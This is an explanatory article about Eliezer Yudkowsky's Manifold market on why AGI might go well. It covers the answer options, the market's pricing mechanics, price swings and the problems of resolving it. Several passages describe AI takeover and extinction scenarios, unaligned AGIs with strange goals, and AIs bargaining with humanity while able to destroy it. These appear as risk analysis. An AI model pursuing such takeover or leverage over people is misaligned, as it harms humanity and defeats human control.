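# Yudkowsky's Manifold market on why AGI might have an okay outcome

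## The question, its answers and how Manifold prices them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, opened the prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* in 2023 on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone by default, but in this market he asked traders to suppose that things had gone well and divide 100% among seventeen explanations. Fifteen are survival stories, lettered A to O, and two are further answers. By February 2026, 593 people had traded on the market. Trading closes in 2200.

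Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct what its makers, or humanity, intend. He collected his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he introduced as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He had already given the core of the argument in a group chat with invited participants in September 2021. In his account, some developer builds a system that grows more capable when its operators add computing power, but for a long time nobody has aligned it well enough to run it at full power without killing everyone. A careful developer may hold back, but rivals catch up between three months and two years later, through their own work or with stolen code, and eventually one of them runs the system at full power. To prevent this, the leader would need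 an aligned AI strong enough to stop everyone else, and Yudkowsky thought that building one would take longer than the lead lasts. He also argues that there would be no second chance after what he calls the "first critical try", the first time an AI is strong enough that a failure of alignment could not be undone.

When a participant asked what researchers should work on instead, Yudkowsky replied that he did not know, and that effort alone did not seem enough to him. The remaining option was to hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model". A miracle in this sense is a fact about AI or people that turns out better than his model allows. If AGI goes well, some part of the model was wrong, and the 2023 market lists candidates for that part.

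### What counts as okay

Isaac King, another Manifold user, had already opened a market called *If we survive general artificial intelligence, what will be the reason?* Yudkowsky described his own market as a duplicate with different options. He also opened a companion market where users could submit their own answers.

Yudkowsky's condition is much stricter than King's title, which mentions only survival. For an outcome to count as okay, the future must contain "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value", and people alive at the time must suffer neither death nor any other awful fate. "Cosmopolitan" here means roughly that the good of many kinds of minds counts, not only that of humans. The maximum is what could have been achieved by a positive Singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence that goes as well as possible. Yudkowsky ties that maximum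 to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his ideal of an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

The first test compares a future with the best attainable one, which would make use of every galaxy that civilization could reach. If an AI left humanity a comfortable Earth forever but used the rest of the universe for purposes of no value, everyone would live, but the outcome would fall far short of the 20% threshold. An outcome also fails if an AI kills everyone now alive and then builds a magnificent future. Readers began arguing about the threshold almost immediately. Because of it, the market's answers don't cover a wide range of outcomes in which people survive but too little of the possible value is achieved.

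### The fifteen stories and two extras

J and C both suppose that alignment is easy, though to different degrees. In J, something close to the usual recipe for a chatbot is enough. Developers train a model to predict or imitate material that humans have produced, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, until it is unfailingly nice, generous to weaker beings and "determined to make the cosmos a lovely place". In C, developers face a real problem and solve it with "prosaic" alignment, meaning extensions of existing machine-learning methods instead of a new theory. Yudkowsky refers to his own predictions in this answer. The work proves easier, safer and faster than he predicts, so whatever the leading coalition tries succeeds within its lead over its rivals. C therefore contradicts the central step of the 2021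 argument, which compares the length of the lead with the time that alignment takes.

In answer M, people have an AI do the "alignment homework", and the plan just works. Yudkowsky's examples of what might make it work are that the helping AI doesn't need to be smart enough to be deadly, and that the proposals human judges find most impressive are also the honest and successful ones.

In answer I, the path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is naturally a slow takeoff. AI capability rises gradually enough for people to learn from each stage before the next. What researchers learn at one stage must also carry over well enough for them to experiment safely at the next, so that they never reach a point where everything depends on an untested method.

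Three answers rely on delay or coordination:

- In B, humanity makes a tremendous effort, holds AI back for long enough and puts enough desperate work into alignment to solve it first.
- In A, countries worldwide prevent powerful AGI until humanity has found another way out of its period of fragility, such as raising human intelligence or uploading, which means copying human minds into computers.
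- In O, early AI makes civilization saner and better at coordinating, and people use that improvement to solve alignment or to slow down. Yudkowsky notes that O can be true together with other answers.

In answer K, the AI race continues, but somebody discovers a new approach that matures fast enough to overtake deep learning, the method behind present systems, and is far easier to align than what Yudkowsky calls "giant inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers". Both conditions are necessary, because a safer method that arrived late would not displace the dangerous one.

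In E, alignment fails but the outcome is good anyway. The AGI ends up with strange motives, and the future that best satisfies them happens to be a universe full of cheerful, conscious life in which existing humans also do well. One trader bought E up from 1% to 8%, reasoning that many kinds of superintelligence might come to value happy experience after reflecting on their goals. In July 2025 Yudkowsky clarified that E does not cover careful alignment work that succeeds, which would count under a different answer.

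The remaining stories are more varied. G is a story in which the premise of the worry is false. Nothing can be so much more capable than modern humanity that it can do without human cooperation, and nothing manages to trick people either. In H, many competing AGIs hold each other in check, and humanity is part of that balance and gets a large share of the cosmos. In D, early AGIs realize that they have the same problem as their makers, because they could not align their own more intelligent successors, and they work on it honestly with humans.

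F is a clever trick that gets good behaviour out of an AGI nobody could otherwise align. Yudkowsky's wording, "blah blah acausal blah blah simulations blah blah", suggests he is dismissive of the idea. It refers to proposals in which an AI bargains with minds it can predict but not contact, or behaves well because it might be living in somebody's simulation.

L and N both depend on wiser or more intelligent people. In L, present civilization collapses before anyone builds powerful AGI, and a wiser one rises. Yudkowsky makes an exception to his condition here, counting L as okay even if many people now alive die. In N, a crash programme to raise human intelligence produces people who can solve alignment in time. Unlike A, N requires no worldwide halt, since AI development hardly slows.

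The catch-all answer is "Something wonderful happens that isn't well-described by any option listed". The last answer is a joke in which Reality is very impressed by an argument that splits the okay outcomes into many categories, and allocates those outcomes more probability. It makes the same point as a warning in the market's description that a long list of ways to survive can make survival sound more likely than it is.

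### How a trade moves a price

Manifold's currency is mana (Ṁ). New users start with Ṁ1,000, and nobody can convert mana into cash. According to Manifold's FAQ, traders buy shares in an answer, and each share pays Ṁ1 if that answer is correct. When J is at 19%, a share in J costs about Ṁ0.19. Someone who thinks J has a 30% chance of being correct has a reason to buy, because 100 shares cost about Ṁ19 and would return about Ṁ30 on average. Buying raises the price, which reduces the expected profit on further shares.

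The seller is often a program, called an automated market maker, that keeps a pool of YES and NO shares for each answer. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is correct and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it is not, so a pair is always worth Ṁ1. The program can therefore create a pair for every mana it receives. When someone buys YES, it gives them YES shares and keeps the NO shares. The price of an answer is the number of NO shares in its pool divided by the total number of shares, so it rises as YES shares become scarce.

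In *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), the Manifold user Eliza gives pool figures for a market with three answers and a Ṁ1,000 subsidy from its creator. Each answer's pool starts with 500 YES and 250 NO shares, which gives a price of 250/750, or 33%. The program keeps the product of the YES and NO shares in each pool constant, here at 125,000. After each purchase, it also adjusts the other answers so that the three prices still add up to 100%.

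Leaving fees aside, a trader who spends Ṁ51 on X receives about 140 shares, at an average of Ṁ0.36 each. The trade raises X from 33% to 39% and lowers Y and Z to 30.5% each. If X proves correct, the trader collects Ṁ140; otherwise, the trader loses the Ṁ51. Raising X from 33% to 80% in one trade would cost about Ṁ886. A bigger subsidy makes every such move more expensive, so the probabilities in a market with little mana behind it are easy to shift.

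Traders can also leave limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a stated price. Manifold fills those before it uses the program.

Manifold handled bets on a list of answers differently when Yudkowsky opened his market. Its older *Guide to Market Types* describes the early system for free-response markets. All the stakes went into one pot, and holders of the winning answer split it in proportion to their shares. Someone with 100 of the 500 winning shares in a Ṁ500 pot received Ṁ100, and later buyers of the same answer could dilute that payout. Traders could not bet directly against an answer, so anyone who thought J was overpriced in the spring of 2023 had to buy all the others. Someone made a duplicate market, also called *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, whose stated difference was that traders could "short options", meaning bet against them. It attracted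 few traders.

Manifold allowed NO bets and limit orders on multiple-choice markets created after 14 June 2023. Yudkowsky's older market later gained both. By November 2025, traders had placed NO bets or orders on E, K and the joke answer. One trader had offered Ṁ10,000 for NO shares in K at 80%. A NO share costs Ṁ0.20 at that level, so the order covered 50,000 shares, and pushing K above 80% would first have required spending about Ṁ40,000 on YES shares against it.

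### What a price of 19% means

J stood at 19% in February 2026. That price is J's share of the okay outcomes, assuming one of them happens, rather than traders' estimate of the overall chance that RLHF or something like it would save the world. A bet on J can pay off only if the outcome is okay. If AGI kills everyone, nobody is left to collect, so a trader choosing between answers has little reason to think about those futures.

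To get from the price to the plain chance that J happens, one has to multiply by the chance of an okay outcome:

P(J and okay) = P(J given okay) × P(okay)

The market supplies the first number on the right, and readers must supply the second themselves. A pessimist who gives an okay outcome a 5% chance puts the probability of J's route at 0.19 × 0.05, or about 1%. An optimist who gives it 90% gets about 17%. Their estimates differ by a factor of eighteen, but they can still agree on the price of J and every other answer, so neither has a reason to trade against the other.

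The same arithmetic determines how prices respond to news. Someone who gives an okay outcome a 20% chance and accepts the February 2026 prices of 19% for J and 9% for M attributes 3.8 percentage points of that 20% to J and 1.8 to M. If an experiment proved that M cannot work and changed nothing else, the chance of an okay outcome would drop to 18.2% and J's price would rise to about 21%, although J itself would be no more likely. News that halved the chance of every route would halve the chance of an okay outcome and leave every price unchanged.

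## Spring 2023: the first prices and the dispute over what counts as okay

A commenter called Jennifer copied out the prices in the online discussion that followed the market's opening in spring 2023. Answer I, a slow takeoff, led the lettered answers at 12%. Next were O (early AI makes civilization saner) at 10%, J (something like RLHF just works) at 8% and M (an AI does the alignment homework) at 7%. B, C and K had 6% each, A had 5%, and D, E and L had 4% each. The other four lettered answers had 2% or less each, and the two unlettered answers shared the remaining 21% or so.

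These prices were easy to move. Jennifer gave most of them twice in the same comment and remarked that some seemed to have changed while she was writing. O is at 10% in one set and 3% in the other, where six other stories, including I and J, are each one percentage point higher. A single trade in O could explain most of the difference, because the prices have to add up to 100%.

Some readers disagreed sharply with the market. Traders had C, in which ordinary alignment methods work in time, at 6% or 7%. One commenter put it between 60% and 90% because they thought alignment was far easier than most other participants did.

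### How much of the market relied on luck

Jennifer found the stories hard to compare, so she asked what each would imply for somebody deciding what to do in 2023. She then added up the prices of the stories that pointed to the same advice, using the set of prices with O at 3%:

| Advice | Stories | Combined price |
|---|---|---|
| Take language models very seriously and engage with them | D, E, F, G, J, M, O | 32% |
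| Keep your day job | C, I | 20% |
| Race to find an alternative or to solve alignment during a delay | B, K | 13% |
| Ignore the current wave of AI and plan for 5 to 200 years ahead | A, L, N | 10.4% |
| Seek power before the machines do | H | 2% |
| No advice (other outcomes) | none | 22.6% |

She also labelled a story as luck if it could turn out well without people being especially competent or active. She applied this label to every story except A, B, K, L and N. In a later calculation she excluded the 22% that traders had placed on other outcomes, and found that 74% of the remainder, or about 58% of the whole market, was on stories that relied mostly on luck.

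The 74% depends on a harsh reading of several answers. Jennifer counted C, I and M as luck, although in C the leading developers work on alignment and finish within their lead, and in I researchers learn from each stage of AI progress. All three require the problem to be easier than Yudkowsky expects, but they also require people to do the work. Moving them out of the luck group would cut its share to 40% or less on either set of prices. Jennifer acknowledged that her paraphrases might have stretched the original meanings.

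She also picked out J, M, E and C, which together had 27%, as the market's default picture of success. In all four, nobody has to slow AI down or make a special effort, because alignment turns out to be fairly easy or, in E, unnecessary. She thought anyone who rejected this picture should argue directly that alignment is hard.

### Why 20%?

The sharpest dispute was about Yudkowsky's threshold for an okay outcome. One critic asked why 20% of the maximum value should count as okay when 0.00002% did not. The critic was thinking of a scenario from Yudkowsky's early writing, in which an AI gives humanity a tiny share of the galaxy and keeps the rest. The critic did not expect this to happen, but thought people would feel great about it if it did.

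A defender answered with "scale sensitivity", arguing that both shares feel infinite to people today, so the difference between them seems unimportant. People who had reached the limit of the smaller share would feel the difference more, because they could have had a million times as much. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* gives an everyday example of the same weakness. Saving 200,000 birds does not move people anywhere near a hundred times as much as saving 2,000, nor will they pay anywhere near that much more.

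The critics still disagreed. One compared AGI to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, and argued that anyone who survives has had an okay outcome even if the ticket loses. Another objected that a perfected human civilization spanning hundreds of galaxies would count as a failure, and thought it disingenuous to warn that AI will almost certainly end badly for humans if "badly" includes such a future.

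A civilization with only hundreds of galaxies fails the test because billions are within reach of one that sets out now at close to the speed of light, and several hundred are less than 0.0001% of the total. But this assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies, which isn't part of Yudkowsky's definition. If value instead grew with the logarithm of that number, each tenfold increase would add the same amount. A civilization with 300 galaxies out of 10 billion would then have about a quarter of the maximum value, and it would pass.

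One commenter held a position between these two. If value is proportional to the share of the reachable universe, going from a millionth to a fifth is about 200,000 times as big an improvement as going from nothing to a millionth, but this commenter still felt that escaping extinction was the bigger step. Another commenter thought the answer depended on whose point of view one takes. People alive today could be delighted with 0.00002%, but someone who wants as much welfare as possible, whoever enjoys it, would regard it as a near-total loss.

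One reply, probably by Yudkowsky himself, called the figure "Arbitrary and personal". The writer explained that things looked bad enough for anything over 20% to be worth grabbing, while much less than that would mean continuing to look. This is a frank statement of preference, but it does not answer the critics' complaint about the word "okay". The charge of disingenuousness is weaker, because Yudkowsky forecasts that AGI will kill everyone, which is not okay by any standard the critics proposed.

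The threshold also combines two goals that other writers separate. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, distinguishes surviving (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction) from flourishing (making the future better if humanity does avoid them). It argues that flourishing has more at stake and gets less attention, but is probably harder to influence. A Manifold trader made a similar point, that the market's condition of capturing a fifth of the possible value seemed much harder to meet than alignment.

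### Would a rebuilt civilization be too late?

The 20% threshold matters most directly for L, in which civilization collapses and a wiser one replaces it. Yudkowsky's exception for L allows for the deaths of many people now alive, but it doesn't mention the threshold. A Manifold trader called AhronMaline later argued that L must therefore be wrong, because too much of the universe would have moved out of reach by the time civilization had crashed and restarted.

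The reachable part of the universe does shrink, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. A ship that leaves today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away, even at almost the speed of light. Measured by the galaxies' current positions, each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by roughly three parts in 16 billion, or about one part in 5 billion.

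At that rate, a civilization that took 10,000 years to recover would lose about 0.0002% of what is reachable now. One that took a million years would lose about 0.02%, and it would take billions of years to lose 80%. AhronMaline's objection therefore fails by a wide margin. Another trader, b575, replied with a better objection, that the result depends on whether the next civilization can use the resources the last one left behind. If it can't rebuild an advanced economy, it will never reach the other galaxies, however many remain within range.

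### Overlapping and missing stories

An answer's price is easiest to interpret if only one answer can be true. Yudkowsky's note that O can be true together with other answers puzzled one reader, who expected several of the leading answers to contribute to success. Another reader found that the answer closest to their own expectation usually added a condition that didn't fit.

One commenter's forecast shows how much the stories can overlap, since it contains parts of A, B, N and O. The commenter gave simple alignment methods about a 2% chance of working and thought humanity would probably need a delay. Some people would see the need and take dramatic action, and a few persuasive but limited catastrophes might win over others. During the delay, researchers might solve alignment with help from narrow AI tools, or more intelligent humans might contribute to the solution. A trader who believed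 this forecast would have to guess which part would eventually count as "the reason".

Other readers described outcomes they could not find on the list. One argued from the history of technology that AGI would prove much less important than its followers expect. The commenter said that hard problems are rarely solved at the first attempt, heavily promoted technologies tend to disappoint, and people who predict an apocalypse or a utopia are usually wrong. In this scenario nobody fully solves alignment, but it doesn't matter because AGI has about as much influence as the internet. The nearest answer was G, in which nothing can become capable enough to manage without human cooperation, and it stood at only about 1.5%. The commenter suspected that the market mostly attracted people who already had strong opinions about AI risk.

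The threshold could also explain G's low price. An AGI no more important than the internet would leave people alive, but it would not take them to other galaxies. They would have to get there some other way for the outcome to count as okay, unless the absence of superhuman AI also made the best attainable future much smaller. A different commenter questioned the historical argument, saying that the world avoided nuclear war in the 1970s and 1980s partly because people took the danger seriously, so the fact that a disaster never happened is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong.

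Several proposals involved bargaining with AI. In one, humans would promise a newly developed AI another solar system if it left the Sun's planets alone. They would help it build and fuel a ship to Alpha Centauri during the years when it could destroy humanity but still had some use for people. The AI would then come to dominate the galaxy, so the bargain would meet Yudkowsky's threshold only if the AI filled its share with things of value. Another commenter imagined a longer partnership in which people treat AIs well, train them on the best examples of human conduct and eventually grant them rights. The commenter admitted that the plan had crucial gaps and would end with a leap of trust.

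Users have added such stories to Yudkowsky's companion market. In their answers, a worldwide moratorium means that nobody ever builds AGI, AIs never develop coherent goals, or a failed AI takeover frightens the world into stopping. Each had less than 2% when 349 people had traded. The top three answers, which together had 41%, were a "truth economy" promoted by a user called Krantz, Yudkowsky finally listening to Krantz, and all of Yudkowsky's mistakes having luckily failed to cancel out. Letting users add answers solves the problem of missing ones, but it also lets them post advertisements and jokes.

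### Tags in place of stories

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, liked the original list but found its answers "long, dense, and partly overlapping", which made it harder to give them relative probabilities. He put them in order and tagged groups of related answers. The tags cover whether people "hit the brakes" on AI development, how much effort goes into alignment, how difficult alignment is, and whether AI's capabilities have a limit. For example, answers J, M and C are tagged "Alignment relatively easy", and E is tagged "Alignment unnecessary".

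The user Tetraspace turned the tags into a Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*. It uses Yudkowsky's definition of okay, but every tag that is true of the outcome pays out, so a trader who expects both a pause and a huge alignment effort can bet on both. When 25 people had traded, "Brakes hit" led at 52%, followed by "Huge alignment effort" at 49% and "Slow and gradual capability gains in AI" at 48%. The thirteen prices added up to 410%, so traders expected about four tags to be true of an okay outcome.

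The market *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* was much smaller than Yudkowsky's, and its prices were correspondingly rough. When it had 17 traders, "Brakes hit" was at 56% and "New AI paradigm" was at 51%. When it had 25, "New AI paradigm" was down to 35%. "Brakes hit" and "Brakes not hit" added up to only 80%. If one of the two has to be true, someone could buy a share of each for a total of Ṁ0.80 and receive Ṁ1, provided the market eventually pays out.

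Jennifer had already worked out how much of the lettered market fell under several of Bensinger's tags, again leaving out other outcomes. The comparison with the tag market is loose, because the traders and dates differ:

| Property of the okay outcome | Lettered stories, spring 2023 | Tag market, 25 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment relatively easy | 49% | 41% |
| Brakes hit | 46% | 52% |
| Enhanced human minds or society | 25% | 28% |
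| Capability limit in AI | 23% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI with bad ends | 10% | 14% |

Most of the figures are fairly close. The big difference is over limits to AI's capabilities, which traders thought much more likely when they could bet on the property directly.

### What a long list does to the prices

Yudkowsky's warning about long lists rests on a known bias. People tend to give an outcome more probability when it is split into many parts and they are asked about each one. Fifteen survival stories at 4% each add up to 60%, and a reader has fifteen chances to find a weak story plausible. The opposite trick makes an outcome look unlikely by presenting it as a long chain of necessary steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give only 11%, if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Yudkowsky calls this error the Multiple Stage Fallacy.

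One trader on Manifold replied that reality was "even more disjunctive" than the list, meaning that things could go well in more ways than Yudkowsky had written down. Readers' suggestions confirm that there are more. But things could also go badly in many ways, and the market lists none of them. Counting the stories on either side is little help without estimating how likely each one is.

The warning applies to readers who take the list as evidence about humanity's chances. It can't apply to the market's total, because the prices add up to 100% however many stories Yudkowsky lists. The way he divided the stories can still affect how traders share out that 100%. A trader with no opinion might start by giving each of the seventeen answers an equal share, about 6%. The three answers that rely on delay or coordination (A, B and O) would then get 18% together, while slow takeoff, a single answer,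 would get 6%. If Yudkowsky had merged those three, they would have started with the same share as slow takeoff.

Adding up the prices of related answers is valid in itself. In spring 2023, when O stood at 10%, A, B and O together had 21%, well ahead of I at 12%, and a consistent trader would have given a single answer combining the three the same 21%. The bias arises when the combined price depends on how many answers the list splits an idea into. Five answers (A, B, C, K and M) stood between 5% and 7%, close to an equal share, which could reflect this bias but could also reflect traders who had thought hard and remained uncertain.

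In the tag market, someone with no opinion about a yes-or-no tag would put it near 50%, and seven of the thirteen tags stood between 35% and 52%. This could explain part of the gap over capability limits. If only a few of the seventeen stories share a property, splitting the probability equally among all the stories pulls that property's total down, while asking about it separately pulls the estimate up towards 50%. Traders who notice such a distortion can profit by betting against it, but their winnings are play money they may not collect for decades.

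## 2023 to 2026: price swings and the problem of resolution

Between spring 2023 and June 2025, J rose from 8% to 23% and overtook I as the leading lettered answer. Stored copies of the market's page show its prices at six points from then until February 2026.

The number of people who have traded never falls, so it is a safer guide to the order of the copies than their storage dates. One copy of Manifold's page was stored in March 2026 but shows 559 traders, fewer than the 578 of September 2025, so its prices must be from before that September. They must also be from after 2 July 2025, because the page includes Yudkowsky's clarification of E from that day.

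In the table, J means that something like RLHF just works, C that ordinary alignment methods work in time, and M that AI does the alignment work. I is a slow takeoff, K is a new and safer kind of AI, and E is an unaligned AGI that happens to want a good universe. A, B and O rely on delay or coordination.

| Prices from | Traders | J | C | M | I | K | E | A+B+O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
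| Spring 2023 | not known | 8% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 21% |
| June 2025 | 553 | 23% | 8% | 9% | 5% | 12% | 1% | 20% |
| July to September 2025 | 559 | 17% | 15% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 3% | 17% |
| September 2025 | 578 | 16% | 7% | 12% | 9% | 14% | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| November 2025 | 582 | 17% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 1.5% | 17.1% |
| December 2025 | 585 | 18% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 33% | 12.3% |
| February 2026 | 593 | 19% | 9% | 9% | 18% | 6% | 1.3% | 14% |

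The clearest change is in J, C and M, the three stories in which alignment is relatively easy. Together they had 21% or 24% of the market in spring 2023, depending on which of Jennifer's two sets of prices one uses, compared with 40% in June 2025 and 37% in February 2026. Their lowest total in the later copies was 31%, in December 2025, when E alone had a third of the market.

No trader's comment explains the rise. Traders may have changed their minds, or different people may have joined. One Manifold user guessed that machine-learning researchers who aren't worried about AI would mostly choose C or J, and perhaps E. If more people like that started trading, the prices of C and J would rise even if no existing trader had learned anything.

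The apparent fall in A, B and O is much less certain. Their combined 21% in spring 2023 includes O at 10%. Using the 3% for O from Jennifer's other set would lower the total to 14%, the same as in February 2026.

Single answers moved far more erratically. C's probability roughly doubled or halved four times in a row from one copy to the next. D, in which early AGIs work honestly with humans on alignment, went from 8% to 1.2%, then to 5%, 11% and 1%. It is hard to think of AI news in 2025 that would justify such swings.

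### How K reached 80%

The biggest known swing took K to about 80% at some point before June 2025, so it is missing from the table. In the Manifold comments, a user called benshindel asked why, and another trader replied that "krantz has strong beliefs about it".

Krantz is the user whose "truth economy" led the companion market. Krantz's *Is establishing a truth economy* compares the idea to a school where people earn money by getting an education, following the news and checking each other's philosophy and history. This isn't a new kind of AI, and Krantz knew it fitted K badly. Krantz would have preferred K to describe a new paradigm in "collective, not artificial" intelligence, and admitted the bet might lose on this technicality. The 80% price was therefore much too high for K as Yudkowsky wrote it, even given the stated beliefs of Krantz, its main backer.

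Krantz also said the main purpose of these bets was "to convey information to intelligent people that have an influence over research", which made the price a form of advertising. Another trader asked whether betting for reasons other than forecasting damages the reputation of prediction markets. The usual defence is that such bettors lose money to better-informed traders, who correct the price. This eventually happened with K. By June 2025 it had fallen to 12%, and anyone who had bought NO shares for Ṁ0.20 at the peak could sell them for about Ṁ0.88.

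The correction wasn't automatic, however. One trader thought K's price was "way too high" but called the market a Keynesian beauty contest. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who win by picking the faces that most other entrants will pick. Someone who expects others to keep K's price high has little reason to bet against it, no matter how unlikely K is.

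Later, a trader with the opposite position suggested that they both sell, so that Krantz could use the mana on questions that would resolve sooner. Krantz refused and was "pretty confident that this could resolve soon".

### The unexplained jump in E

E rose from 1.5% in November 2025 to 33% in December, nearly twice the price of J, and was back at 1.3% by February 2026. Traders gave no reason for either move in their comments. The argument that many superintelligences might come to value happy experience was already on the page in June 2025, when E was at 1%. Yudkowsky narrowed E with a clarification in July, which should have lowered its price if it had any effect.

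Buying E lowers the price of every other answer, yet J rose slightly between November and December, while D fell from 11% to 1% and C from 13% to 7%. Somebody must also have bought J or bet against other answers.

When answer E collapsed, answer I gained the most, rising from 5% to 18%. Part of this rise is arithmetic. If E had disappeared in December and the other answers had grown in proportion, answer I would have reached about 7.5%. The other ten points or so must have come from people buying answer I or betting against its rivals. The only recent argument for answer I in the comments was already there in November, when it was at 7%. A trader had argued that an AI good enough at strategic planning would refuse to build a successor that immediately destroyed everything it cared about, and that many humans already plan well enough to see this. But an AI that refuses for this reason fits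 answer D at least as well as answer I.

### How little mana it took

Total trading on the market, rounded to the nearest Ṁ10,000, was Ṁ370,000 in both November 2025 and February 2026. People therefore traded less than about Ṁ10,000 in between, the amount ten new users receive in total when they sign up. That was enough to move E from 1.5% to 33% and back, and to more than double the price of I.

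The market may have been even thinner earlier. When total trading was around Ṁ150,000, a user reported that Manifold's interface showed a Ṁ3 bet moving an answer from 0% to 10%, and into fourth place. The user asked whether this could be right, since the market had a subsidy of about Ṁ20,000. Another user asked why prices had been "insanely erratic" for a week, and why traders kept pushing fairly plausible answers below 0.5% when an equal split would give each answer about 6%. One person replied that the probabilities were very easy to move.

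People also moved prices by mistake. A trader commented on the February 2026 copy that they had bought enough L to push its price higher than intended and wanted someone to take the shares, because selling them back to the automated market maker seemed a waste.

In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov lists Manifold questions about AI catastrophes and notes that many are illiquid, meaning that few people trade on them and small bets move the price.

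Because these prices are so easy to move, the median of several copies is a better guide than any single copy. Over the six copies from June 2025 to February 2026, the median is 17.5% for J, 9% for M, 8.5% for C, 8% for K, 7.5% for I and 1.7% for E. J ranked first among the lettered answers in every copy except December's. The order of M, C, K and I means very little, because the gaps between their medians are far smaller than their usual swings. The 18% for I in February 2026 is twice its next-highest price in these copies, so it isn't good evidence of a lasting change of opinion about slow takeoff.

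### Two copies with different prices

The duplicate market that allowed bets against answers from the start belongs to the Manifold user Christopher King. In December 2025, when 13 people had traded on it, K led its list of answers at 20%, followed by I at 10% and C at 8%. J was at 4%, less than a quarter of its price in Yudkowsky's market that month.

Those prices were old. K was also at 20% on Manifold in September 2024, with I at 12%, C at 10% and J at 5%. J, C and M together had 22%, about the same as in Yudkowsky's market in spring 2023. Over the fifteen months after September 2024, two more people joined and total trading rose from Ṁ2,539 to Ṁ2,634. King's market therefore mostly reflects what eleven people thought by 2024, so its low price for J is weak evidence that Yudkowsky's traders were wrong about J in 2025.

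Whichever price a trader believed, they could have profited from the gap by buying YES on J for Ṁ0.04 in King's market and NO for Ṁ0.82 in Yudkowsky's, where YES was at Ṁ0.18. The two shares would have cost Ṁ0.86 together and returned Ṁ1 if both markets eventually paid out on the same answer. Few people seem to have thought the profit was worth the wait.

In July 2025, two answers in Yudkowsky's companion market were about one user's project: the truth economy, at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%. The market was fairly large by comparison, with Ṁ170,000 of trading on Manifold, but these two answers still held 29% of the probability. Having more traders doesn't help much if most of them make a small bet and leave while one enthusiast keeps buying.

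### The dead cannot collect

One trader expected Yudkowsky's market to be less accurate than usual because "you can't collect if you're dead". This is a serious objection to a market on whether AI will kill everyone. People who correctly bet on extinction get nothing, so they have no reason to bet, and the price of extinction will be too low.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) and Yudkowsky got around the problem in a bet that paid the pessimist first. Caplan, who considers the fear of AI fanciful, gave Yudkowsky $100 at the start, which Yudkowsky can spend while the world still exists. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

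Yudkowsky's Manifold market doesn't need this arrangement because it never pays anyone for predicting extinction, and extinction would hurt the holders of every answer equally. Answer L, the collapse and rebuilding of civilization, is an exception because it can come true even if many people now alive die, so those who bet on it may be right but never collect.

The delay before resolution is a bigger problem than death. A trader who gives J a 30% chance expects to turn Ṁ19 into Ṁ30 if things go well, but the same Ṁ19 would grow to Ṁ30 in a little over nine years if it earned 5% a year on questions that resolve sooner. Anyone who expects to wait longer than that would do better with those questions, even though J looks far too cheap. Delay affects A and L more than J, because J could come true soon, whereas A requires a long worldwide halt and L requires a new civilization. Traders therefore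 have less reason to keep the prices of A and L at their true probabilities.

The largest errors don't last because traders can profit from correcting them by selling before the market resolves. A NO share in E cost Ṁ0.67 in December 2025 and was worth almost Ṁ0.99 by February, a gain of nearly half in about two months. Traders gain much less from correcting small errors. If J is at 19% and should be at 16%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.81 and would rise to only Ṁ0.84, and no event that is certain to happen soon will force the price to move. Because mana can't be exchanged for cash, even the larger gains bring little except status and the chance to bet again.

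### Who decides, and when

Resolution is the decision that closes a market and pays holders of the correct answer. On Manifold, the person who opened the market normally makes this decision. Manifold has said it will resolve both King's copy and the companion market itself, but Yudkowsky's lettered market has no such notice. One trader assumed Yudkowsky would resolve it after AGI arrives, and another reader supposed he would ask the AI. Kendiukhov's list includes a market on whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

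Yudkowsky's description doesn't specify when the market should be resolved. Choosing a time is difficult because at least 20% of the best attainable value must be realised, and most of that value lies in other galaxies. A ship leaving now could travel at most about 174 light-years before trading closes in 2200, and our own galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so nobody will be able to observe by then that the condition has been met. Whoever resolves the market will have to forecast whether it will be, probably by judging what the most powerful AIs want and whether anything could still stop them.

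A commenter on C worried that people would make this judgement too early. They would argue about which story had come true while the systems were still "not exactly AGI" and not exactly aligned, and would wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. In Yudkowsky's view, the decisive test is the first critical try, and an AI too weak to take over may behave well before then whether or not its alignment would survive that test. An early verdict would therefore tend to favour J or C. A trader who expects an early verdict has a reason to buy J without believing in it, so part of J's price may reflect how traders expect people to judge the outcome.

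### Shared credit and borderline cases

The user MugaSofer objected that the answers are not mutually exclusive and expected several of them to contribute if humanity survives. Another user replied with the rule from Isaac King's earlier market. King would choose the answer closest to the reason people didn't all die. If several reasons had contributed significantly, he "may resolve to a mix among them".

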